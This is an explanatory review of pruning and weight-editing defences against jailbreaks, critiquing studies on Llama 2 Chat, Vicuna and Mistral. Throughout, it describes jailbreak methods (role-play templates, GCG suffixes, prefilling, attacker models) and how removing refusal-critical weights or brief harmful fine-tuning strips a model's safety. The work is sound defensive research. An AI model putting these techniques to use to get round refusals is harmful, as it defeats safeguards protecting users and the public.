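# Pruning and filtering model weights as a defence against jailbreak prompts

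## Jailbreaks, model weights and how pruning chooses what to remove

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers usually defend against jailbreaks by training the model further or by screening its inputs and outputs. A smaller family of defences directly changes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Parameter filtering tests weights, or changes to weights, against a criterion and removes those that fail. A few related methods rewrite the weights of selected layers instead of deleting them.

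Pruning began as a way to make neural networks smaller. In 2024, researchers reported that mild compression could make some chat models refuse more jailbreak prompts. By 2026, other researchers were looking for the weights that support harmful answers and deleting only those.

### Why a prompt can get round refusal training

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, typically with a mixture of the methods described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for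 the kind people prefer. Direct preference optimisation gets a similar effect by training the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their 330 harmful requests. The base version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start its answers with a refusal. The researchers also compared the two models' predictions along harmful answers and found that the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

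They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises one. Both methods therefore give the model little practice at stopping once it has begun to comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, but relies on the 2024 work for the claim.

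An older account, in *Jailbroken* (2023), starts from the training goals and names two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can set these goals against each other, for instance by asking the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking opening that makes a refusal awkward. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to areas that its safety training did not cover. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), gives encoded text and switches of language as examples.

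Both accounts fit a proposal by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, that refusal works as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. If so, a change to the weights could help either by making the gate harder to get past or by damaging the abilities behind it.

### The attacks, the attackers and the other defences

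Tests of weight-based defences draw on five families of attack:

- Hand-written templates wrap the request in a fixed text; Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used role-play, shifts of attention and claims of special privilege.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens that a search procedure attaches to the request; the standard method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's own gradients to make a compliant opening more likely.
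- Evolved prompts come from a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the more successful candidates; AutoDAN produces readable text this way.
- Attacker models are language models that rewrite a prompt in the light of the target's replies; PAIR refines one line of attempts, while TAP grows a tree of them and cuts weak branches (its authors call this pruning too, but it has nothing to do with weights).
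- Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer itself, and the model continues from there.

GCG and prefilling both target the opening of the model's response. A GCG suffix is designed to make the model produce a compliant opening, while prefilling writes the opening in directly. As Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models more tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

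An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish a black-box attacker, who can only send prompts and read the replies, from a white-box attacker, who holds the weights and can compute gradients. PAIR and TAP need only black-box access. GCG and AutoDAN ordinarily need white-box access, though an attacker can build a prompt on one model and send it to another. Prefilling requires control over how the answer starts, which anyone running the model on their own machine has and some commercial interfaces have offered.

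The protection from a weight-editing defence depends heavily on who holds the weights, because anyone who has them can train the model again. Qi and colleagues did so with 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. If the unedited model is still available for download, an attacker can simply use that instead. Weight editing therefore makes most sense where the provider keeps the weights and users can only send text to the model. Even there, old attack prompts are a mild test compared with an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or optimises against the defended model.

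Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: filters on the prompt, safety instructions in the system prompt, fine-tuning, controls on the generation process, and filters on the finished answer. Weight editing is closest to fine-tuning. *SoK*, a separate survey centred on AI agents by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts model editing and safety training in one category because both change the model before anyone uses it. A prompt filter often transfers from one model to another, but it adds work to every request. Fine-tuning adds almost nothing per request but requires curated data and a new training run for each model. Pruning also adds almost nothing per request, and it replaces the training run with a round of scoring that needs much less computation. Hasan and colleagues add that it can be combined with other defences. Pruning also has the drawbacks that Mia and colleagues list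 for the whole category: the defender needs access to the model, protection may weaken on other model families or unfamiliar attacks, and editing the model does not by itself protect an agent's memory or tools.

### Weight matrices, sparsity and calibration data

A modern language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both do most of their work through weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. If a matrix $W$ receives the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, it computes each output as a weighted sum:

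$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to output $i$, and row $i$ contains every weight that feeds output $i$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero removes only that connection. Matrices like $W$ hold about 99% of the parameters in the models studied in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

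Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, and interpreting it requires knowing which weights were counted. If the attention matrices hold a third of a model's weights, for example, pruning only those matrices to 20% sparsity removes under 7% of the whole model. The pattern of zeros can also matter. Some methods select weights individually, while 2:4 pruning zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that certain chips can use to run faster.

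Pruning takes two steps, which Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) call scoring and thresholding in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. Scoring gives each weight an importance score, a number that estimates how much the weight matters for some behaviour. Thresholding then removes weights using a cut-off on those scores. Most scores depend on calibration data, the example texts that researchers run through the model to see how it behaves. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a public collection of web text. They used the same passages as an earlier pruning method so that the choice of texts would not affect their comparison of the two methods.

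The ranking of weights depends on the texts used to produce it, which allows a compression tool to be used for safety. Texts in which a model refuses harmful requests can be used to find the weights that matter for refusing, and texts in which it complies can be used to find those that matter for complying. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted only the activity on the answer's tokens, and not on the prompt's, because the answer was the behaviour they wanted to trace.

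### Three importance scores

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, its size without the sign:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

Magnitude pruning needs no data, but it ignores the size of the signal each weight multiplies, which is a serious omission in large models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few internal signals grow about 100 times larger than the typical one. A small weight on one of these signals can matter more than a large weight on a weak signal.

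Their own score, Wanda (for "weights and activations"), multiplies the two:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$: square its value at every calibration token, add up the squares and take the square root. The product has an exact meaning. It is the size of the change in output $i$, measured across the calibration tokens, when that single weight becomes zero and the inputs stay the same. Consider one row with four weights:

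| Weight | Norm of its input | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At 25% sparsity, the row loses one weight. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is the smallest, though Wanda ranks it as the most important. Wanda removes the fourth weight, the largest, because its input is so weak that the output hardly depends on it.

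Wanda compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its connections. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than ranking a whole layer together. The method needs one forward pass through the model and no gradients or retraining. The intact LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven language tasks. With half the weights in its linear layers removed, it averaged 54.2% after Wanda and 46.9% after magnitude pruning. SparseGPT, an older and slower method, uses a closely related score and then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

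Wanda looks no further than the output of one matrix. It cannot tell whether a change there makes a given answer more likely or less likely. The SNIP score can, because it works from the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds an answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. Taking the weight from its present value to zero is a step of $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by about $-W_{ij}\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}$. The signed SNIP score is the same product without the leading minus:

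$$I_{ij} = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) introduced the idea in *SNIP* for untrained networks. Measuring the effect of each removal exactly would take a separate run for every connection, but the gradient can be used to estimate all the effects in one forward and one backward pass. Lee and colleagues discarded the sign of each estimate, reasoning that the network needs a connection to learn if its effect is large in either direction. Wei and colleagues also used absolute values.

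Orgad and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on harmful answers, and they kept the sign of the result. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, that probability would fall to about 90% of what it was ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$). Zeroing a weight with a score of +0.1 should instead make the harmful answer more likely. Ranking by absolute value would give both weights the same priority for removal.

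The sign also affects the average over many examples. A weight that scores −0.1 on one harmful answer and +0.1 on another has an average score of zero if the signs are kept and 0.1 if they are dropped. Keeping the signs therefore favours weights whose scores have the same sign across many harmful answers.

This estimate covers one weight at a time and assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight shrinks. It doesn't account for the combined effect of removing thousands of weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which applies a similar procedure, uses the approximation only to choose candidates, then deletes them all at once without scoring again. Only a test of the pruned model can show whether the deletion worked.

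### Which end of the ranking to cut

These scores allow two strategies, one that removes the lowest-scoring weights and one that removes the highest-scoring. General pruning is the first kind, and removes weights that matter little for anything. Hasan and colleagues took this approach, using Wanda to score the weights. It does not target harmful behaviour, so any gain in safety is a side effect that needs its own explanation.

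Targeted pruning defends a model by removing harm-supporting weights, those whose removal makes it less able to produce harmful answers. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, and Orgad and colleagues both take this approach, but they score weights differently. Harm-supporting weights are distinct from refusal-critical weights, whose removal jailbreaks the model, so that it stops refusing but otherwise works normally.

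Targeted pruning runs into an obvious difficulty. Writing a harmful answer takes grammar, facts and the ability to follow an instruction, so a list of the top weights for harmful answers will include many that every answer needs. Wei and colleagues dealt with the overlap by taking a set difference, and Orgad and colleagues adopted it:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{target}}(q) - S^{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

The first set holds the top $q$ per cent of weights for the target behaviour, and the second holds the top $p$ per cent for ordinary tasks. Pruning sets a weight to zero only if it is in the first set but not the second.

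In an example with ten numbered weights, weights 2, 5 and 9 rank in the top 30% for harmful answers, and weights 1, 2, 5 and 7 rank in the top 40% for ordinary tasks. Pruning deletes the weights that are in the first group but not the second, so it removes only weight 9. Weights 2 and 5 stay even though they support harmful answers. Protecting only the top 20% for ordinary tasks, say weights 1 and 2, would mean deleting weight 5 as well, which would probably suppress more harm but also make the model less useful. The two percentages therefore need tuning, and Orgad and colleagues chose theirs using separate validation data.

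The same formula can find weights behind different behaviours, depending on the target. Wei and colleagues used refusals as the target behaviour and found refusal-critical weights, while Orgad and colleagues used harmful answers and found harm-supporting ones. In either case, the method can succeed only if the target behaviour and ordinary answers depend on partly different weights. If harmful answers depended on exactly the same weights as ordinary answers, subtracting one set from the other would leave nothing to remove, or the deletions would wreck the model.

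### Attack success, over-refusal and utility

Judging a pruned model requires three measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or attack prompts, that produce a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, measured by benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics or open conversation.

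A program that answered every message with the same apology would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Some real defences come close to this. Mia and colleagues tested two, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, that let through no harmful answers on a standard test set but also rejected all of its harmless prompts. Utility benchmarks do not always reveal this problem. In comparisons by Si and colleagues, one model with a fine-tuned defence refused every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test, yet its utility score was slightly higher than the undefended model's (8.16 against 8.07). The two tests use different prompts, so a model can refuse harmless prompts in one and still give helpful answers in the other.

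Papers define "defense success rate" differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues use it for the relative reduction in attack success, so a defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 10% scores 75%. Mia and colleagues use it for the share of harmful prompts the model handles safely, which gives the same defence 90%.

A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases. Hasan and colleagues counted any attempt at the task, even an irrelevant or incorrect one. Orgad and colleagues used a classifier that gives a low score to replies without specific, relevant content. The choice of test matters more than usual for pruning, because a damaged model may ramble. The refusal-phrase test counts rambling as a successful jailbreak, while the classifier scores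 it as close to harmless.

The choice of judge can even create false differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same replies with two judges. The judge that searched for refusal phrases put attack success at 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge that read the content put them at 17.2% and 18.4%. Part of the gap arose because the phrase list used straight apostrophes, while many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals used curly ones.

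## General pruning of Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral

Hasan and colleagues first proposed that pruning might protect a model against jailbreaks. They posted their first results in January 2024 and published the final version at a workshop that November. They applied Wanda, a compression method that scores each weight by combining its size with the strength of its input, to three chat models without retraining them. The procedure did not target harmful behaviour, but Llama 2 Chat refused more jailbreak prompts after they removed a fifth of its attention weights.

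### The prompts, the models and the judge

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, security threats and cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and dangerous practices, and unlawful activities. They put each task into ten jailbreak templates, for a total of 2,250 prompts. One template, KEVIN, tells the model to answer as a lawless user of the message board 4chan who never refuses a question. When the task asked for drug combinations with stronger effects, the unpruned Llama 2 Chat stayed in character and suggested several. The pruned model also began its answer as Kevin, but then refused. This is a single chosen example, but it is interesting because safety-trained models usually have difficulty refusing once they have begun to play along.

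All three models have about seven billion parameters. Llama 2 Chat was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while the other two were fine-tuned without RLHF. Vicuna 1.3 is a version of Meta's original LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online, and Mistral Instruct v0.2 comes from the French company Mistral. The researchers pruned the attention layers of each model to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. One of the pruned models is available for download, and its model card, *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 attention sparsity 20*, describes the same method, with no retraining or adjustment of the remaining weights.

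These percentages refer to the attention weights alone. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights:

$$32 \times 4 \times 4096^2 \approx 2.15 \text{ billion}$$

Attention weights make up 32% of Llama 2 Chat's 6.74 billion weights, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 6% of the model. One of the paper's captions gives the pruned share as 20% of the model's weights, about three times the actual figure.

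To score the replies, Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 150 replies that they had labelled by hand. This judge classed each reply as refused, incomplete (the model tried, but the answer was irrelevant, inadequate or wrong) or correct. The researchers counted both incomplete and correct replies as successful jailbreaks. The judge agreed with them on all 59 validation examples, which is reassuring, but 59 examples are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. A judge that errs on 5% of replies would still get all 59 right about one time in twenty. The researchers had also picked the examples to cover every category and template instead of drawing them at random.

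### More refusals at 20% sparsity, fewer at 30%

Llama 2 Chat refused more prompts as attention sparsity rose to 20%, but at 30% it refused fewer than before pruning. Hasan and colleagues report the gain as "an average of 8.5% increase in the refusal rates" across the five categories, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a model refused 60% of prompts before pruning, its refusal rate would rise to 68.5% in the first case and 65.1% in the second. Vicuna's refusal rate rose less than Llama 2 Chat's, and Mistral's hardly changed.

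The average for Llama 2 Chat hides large differences between templates. An earlier version of the paper by Hasan and colleagues lists the refusal rates for each template and category. Averaging over the categories gives these figures for seven of the ten templates:

| Template | Unpruned | 20% attention sparsity | 30% attention sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONGPT | 72% | 84% | 86% |
| SIM | 87% | 98% | 86% |
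| DAN | 42% | 52% | 54% |
| KEVIN | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| TOMNJERRY | 48% | 49% | 17% |
| GAME | 31% | 27% | 10% |
| TRANSLATOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Benchmark scores for the pruned models differ slightly between the two versions of the paper, so the final refusal rates may differ too, but the differences between templates are large enough to matter. At 20% sparsity, refusals rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for PERSONGPT, SIM and DAN, barely changed for KEVIN, TOMNJERRY and TRANSLATOR, and fell slightly for GAME. A different choice of ten templates could have given a noticeably larger or smaller average, so the 2,250 prompts are much weaker evidence than 2,250 unrelated prompts would be.

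The reversal at 30% also varied by template. Refusals fell sharply for GAME and TOMNJERRY, while DAN and PERSONGPT stayed above their original levels. Hasan and colleagues noticed that GAME and TOMNJERRY, the more complex templates, drew less informative and less malicious answers from every model, pruned or not. Since the judge counted even confused attempts as jailbreaks, some of the apparent loss of safety at 30% could come from a damaged model failing to follow a complicated prompt. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish that from an increase in useful harmful answers.

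### What pruning cost in usefulness

The researchers ran the pruned models through a set of standard benchmarks. For Llama 2 Chat, the results included:

| Test | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
| ARC (school science questions) | 52.90 | 52.90 | 53.41 | 53.41 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
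| AltQA (finding a number in a document) | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 6.943 | 7.019 | 7.158 | 7.259 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

At 20% sparsity the losses were small. The MMLU score fell by less than one point. The GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points, nearly 8% of an already low score, and by 30% sparsity it had fallen by over a fifth. Small changes on GSM8K are hard to interpret, because Llama 2 Chat scored worse at 10% sparsity than at 20%, and Vicuna's results depended on the test setup. In the earlier version, which included five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna's score roughly doubled at 20% sparsity, from 5.69 to 11.30, whereas in the published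 version, which included none, it fell from 6.37 to 5.91.

The researchers used AltQA to test whether pruning made models lose track of long prompts, which could by itself stop them from following a jailbreak template. The AltQA documents run to about 2,000 tokens, much longer than any of the jailbreak prompts, and the researchers changed the numbers in them so that a model could not answer from memory. Llama 2 Chat did almost as well on them at 20% sparsity as it did before pruning.

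Hasan and colleagues conclude from results like these that the extra refusals don't come from a weaker grasp of language or of the task. That is fair for the abilities they tested, but they did not measure over-refusal. Every prompt in their safety tests was harmful, so a model that had become quicker to refuse anything unusual would have scored as safer. Benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and retrieval also don't show whether a model still follows long and peculiar instructions, and most jailbreak templates consist of such instructions.

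### Did safer models gain more?

Llama 2 Chat, the safest of the three models before pruning, gained the most from it, while Mistral, the least safe, gained almost nothing. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps in proportion to how safe a model already is. This is plausible because pruning only removes weights and cannot teach a model what to refuse. It could at most strengthen refusals learned in earlier training, and Vicuna and Mistral had few of these, since neither refused more than about 30% of the prompts built on any one template.

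But three models are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in more than safety. The same sparsity setting changed them by different amounts. Mistral 7B has smaller attention matrices than Llama 2 7B because groups of its attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) share some of their weights. Pruning 20% of the attention weights therefore removes less than 4% of Mistral, compared with 6% of Llama 2. Perplexity on WikiText suggests an even wider gap. At 20% sparsity, it rose by 3.1% for Llama 2 Chat, 2.7% for Vicuna and 0.05% for Mistral.

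The safer a model was at the start, the more pruning disturbed it. Mistral may have stayed unsafe because it had little refusal training to build on, or because pruning barely affected it. Pruning Mistral until its perplexity had risen as much as Llama 2's would help distinguish these explanations. Testing models from one family with different amounts of safety training would be better still.

A similar problem affects the choice of layers. In an additional experiment on Llama 2 Chat, the researchers applied 20% sparsity to the attention layers alone, to the MLPs alone, and to all the linear layers. Pruning the attention layers gave the most refusals, so they used it in the main experiments. But the MLPs hold about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so the three treatments removed about 6%, 13% and 19% of the whole model, respectively. Attention pruning might have done best because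 attention plays a special role in jailbreaks, or because it did the least damage to the model. The second explanation is plausible, since heavier pruning of the attention layers also reduced refusals.

### AdvBench and an optimised attack

Hasan and colleagues repeated the template test with requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions that many jailbreak papers use. Unpruned Llama 2 Chat already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts. The count rose to 5,704 at 10% sparsity and 5,706 at 20%, then fell to 5,695 at 30%. The pattern matches the main experiment, but there was almost no room for improvement. Successful jailbreaks fell from 21 to 14 at 20% sparsity, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about three times in ten if pruning had no effect ($p \approx 0.3$). They present this as evidence that pruning works on AdvBench too, but a difference of seven prompts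 out of 5,720 is too small to support that claim.

A more demanding test used GCG, the attack that searches for a suffix with the help of the model's gradients. The researchers ran it separately against the unpruned Llama 2 Chat and each pruned version, which makes it an adaptive attack. Because of the computing cost, they tried only the first ten AdvBench requests, with 500 search steps for each:

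| Attention sparsity | Successful attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 4 |

Hasan and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement at 30%, with $p = 0.03$. That value matches a standard comparison of two proportions, which relies on an approximation that is poor for samples this small. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation, gives about 0.09. It can be worked out by hand. Suppose that pruning made no difference and that four of the twenty attacks were bound to succeed. The chance that all four would fall on the unpruned model is

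$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.043$$

and counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles it to 0.087. The researchers also compared four pruned models with the original, so they had four chances to find a lucky result. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by four, which gives about 0.35.

At 20% sparsity, the setting that worked best against the hand-written templates, GCG succeeded exactly as often as it had before pruning. Protection was complete at 30% and absent again at 40%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that protection peaks at a higher sparsity for GCG than for the templates because GCG is a stronger attack and calls for heavier pruning, but this pattern looks more like noise in ten trials than a peak. This small experiment therefore offers no good evidence that general pruning protects a model against an attacker who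 can optimise prompts against the pruned version.

### The regularisation explanation

Hasan and colleagues propose that compression with Wanda affects refusals because it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely, so that it copes better with unfamiliar inputs. They point to earlier work in which pruned image classifiers lost less accuracy on noisy pictures. Jailbreak templates are also unfamiliar inputs. If safety training fails on them because it has not generalised far enough, removing some weakly used weights might help the model apply its existing refusals more widely.

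They support this account with measurements of attention and perplexity in Llama 2 Chat, and with an experiment on a much simpler kind of model.

In an attention layer, each token spreads a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. The entropy of this spread, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$, is low when most of the weight falls on a few tokens. An even spread over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, while a spread of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. After pruning, the average entropy on the harmful prompts fell by up to about 0.035, so attention became slightly more concentrated.

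To see where the attention went, the researchers defined a metric called IgnoreJailbreak. It starts from the tokens of the harmful task and asks what share of their attention goes to other parts of the same task, as opposed to the template around it:

$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T}\;\sum_{j \in T,\; j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in T}\;\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $T$ is the set of tokens in the task. Both sums also run over all prompts, layers and attention heads. A value of 0.03 means that 3% of the task's attention stays within the task and 97% goes to the rest of the prompt.

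IgnoreJailbreak rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did, which is the best match between the explanation and the safety results. Entropy fits less well, because attention stayed about as sharp at 30% sparsity as at 20%, while refusals dropped. The changes in IgnoreJailbreak are also small. Its values range from about 0.026 to 0.033, so pruning redirected less than one percentage point of the task's attention. The metric also leaves out the tokens of the answer, where the model either refuses or complies. Because pruning removed weights from the attention layers, attention would have changed somewhat even if this had nothing to do with refusals. Measuring IgnoreJailbreak in Mistral, where refusals hardly changed, would have been a useful check, but the researchers did this analysis only on Llama 2.

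Hasan and colleagues also compared how well the unpruned model and the 20% pruned model predicted the prompts, using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. For each harmful task, they computed the perplexity of the plain request and the average perplexity of the same request inside the ten templates. When a plain request had the same perplexity under both models, its templated versions had higher perplexity under the pruned model. Pruning raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text only slightly. The researchers take these results to mean that pruning makes a model more sensitive to artificial prompts, and they describe the pruned model as successfully detecting them.

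"Detecting" is too strong a word here. A higher perplexity means that the model predicts the template less well, and the experiment does not link that to refusals. A slightly damaged model might do worse on any strange text, and the researchers did not test strange but harmless text for comparison. The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a regulariser should normally improve a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs, yet the evidence for regularisation here is that the model got worse at predicting them. The researchers reply that it may be better for a model not to fit such prompts too closely. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that refusals generalise better after pruning.

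The last piece of evidence comes from linear regression rather than language models. The researchers generated artificial data in which an outcome depends on 20, 200 or 1,000 strongly correlated features plus random noise. They fitted an ordinary least-squares regression, removed the 30% of coefficients with the lowest Wanda scores, and compared the errors on fresh data. They ran 60 trials in each of twelve settings.

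The average error fell in eleven of the twelve settings, and in nine the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 features, low noise and high correlation, the error fell from 1.48 to 1.45. With three times the noise, it rose from 2.50 to 2.56. The improvements were small, 2% at most and often below 0.1%.

The experiment was meant to show that Wanda can act as a regulariser when inputs are correlated, as the signals inside a language model are. But the training and test data came from the same random process. The introduction to the paper presents the experiment as evidence about shifts between domains, and it contains no such shift, whereas the whole difficulty with jailbreaks is that they differ from what the model saw in training. The reported errors are also hard to reconcile with the description. For 20 features ($d$), 1,000 training points ($n$) and noise with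 a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, standard theory predicts a test error of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right) \approx 0.041$$

which is far below 1.48. The actual set-up probably differed from the published one in some way, and that makes it difficult to say what the small improvements mean.

Regularisation may explain these results, but they could also be explained by light pruning making the model slightly less inclined to follow elaborate instructions. Many templates work by getting the model to follow such an instruction over its refusal training, so this change would produce more refusals and hardly affect scores on short factual questions. Putting harmless tasks into the same ten templates would help to decide between the two explanations. If the pruned model had become better at recognising harm, it should still play Kevin when asked for a pancake recipe. If it dropped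 the role or refused, the extra safety would come at least partly from a weaker response to the template.

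## Removing the weights that matter least for refusal

The general pruning tested on Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral ranked weights without regard to safety. In the same year, Wei and colleagues ranked weights by their importance for refusal. They mainly wanted to know why safety training is so easy to undo, but they also found that deleting the lowest-ranked weights made the model slightly harder to jailbreak. They tested only the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are now old, but later researchers have kept using their methods.

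### Scoring weights on refusals and on ordinary answers

Wei and colleagues collected refusals by giving 420 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 Chat, and kept another 100 requests for testing. They took ordinary answers from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public set of instructions and responses, after filtering out safety-related examples. They computed SNIP and Wanda scores on 128 examples of each kind, and used the set difference to separate the weights critical for refusal from those that ordinary answers also depend on.

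They also looked for larger patterns than single weights. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, called ranks, each of which contributes to the output in one direction only. Their method, ActSVD, finds the ranks that matter most for a given set of answers. If $X$ holds the inputs that a matrix $W$ receives on those answers, ActSVD looks for the simpler matrix $\widehat{W}$, with at most $r$ ranks, that changes the outputs least:

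$$\widehat{W} = \underset{\text{rank}\,\widehat{W}\,\le\, r}{\arg\min}\; \lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_F^2$$

The solution comes from a singular value decomposition of $WX$, a standard way of finding the directions that carry most of a set of outputs. If the columns of $U$ are the top $r$ directions, then $\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$. The new matrix produces the original outputs with everything outside those directions removed.

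Suppose a matrix outputs two numbers, and when the model refuses, this output always lies close to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Keeping only the part of each output along that direction turns (3.1, 3.9) into (2.99, 3.98), so refusals hardly change. An output of (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to that direction, becomes zero.

To separate refusing from ordinary answering, the researchers ran ActSVD on both refusals and ordinary answers. They took the part of the matrix that mattered for refusals and used an orthogonal projection to remove anything in the directions that ordinary answers use. This projection is the rank-level equivalent of the set difference used for individual weights.

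In Llama 2 Chat, the refusal-critical regions made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks, and removing them disabled refusal but largely preserved utility. Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may help explain why safety training is brittle. They also found that the top weights for refusals overlapped less with the top weights for ordinary answers in the MLPs than in the attention layers.

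### Deleting the other end of the ranking

Wei and colleagues suspected that the weights least important for refusal might be bad for safety, so they ran the reverse experiment. They deleted the weights with the lowest refusal scores from all the linear layers of the 7B model, at a range of sparsity levels, and compared the results with deleting weights at random. They repeated each run with three random seeds and reported only the pruned models whose average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%.

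Plain harmful requests left no room for improvement, since they almost never succeeded at any sparsity up to 55%. The researchers therefore used two attacks:

- In the decoding attack, they dropped the system prompt and the markers that normally set off a user's message, sampled five answers to each request, and counted a success if any of the five was harmful.
- In the suffix attack, they added strings that GCG had found in advance, using the three that worked best.

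The suffix and decoding attacks both succeeded slightly less often after pruning by either score. Wei and colleagues show the size of this drop only in graphs, and call it slight in one place and marginal in another. Random deletion made the model less safe and pushed its accuracy below 50% once about 10% of the weights had been removed. Removing the ranks least relevant to refusal also made the decoding attack succeed less often, but the suffix attack's success rate went up and down.

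The results for the 13B model were similar but weaker. Pruning by SNIP score or removing ranks slightly reduced the success of the decoding attack, but pruning by Wanda score made the model easier to attack. The SNIP gain appeared above 40% sparsity according to the paper's text, but below 40% according to the graph's caption. The suffixes never worked on the unpruned 13B model, so pruning could not reduce their success.

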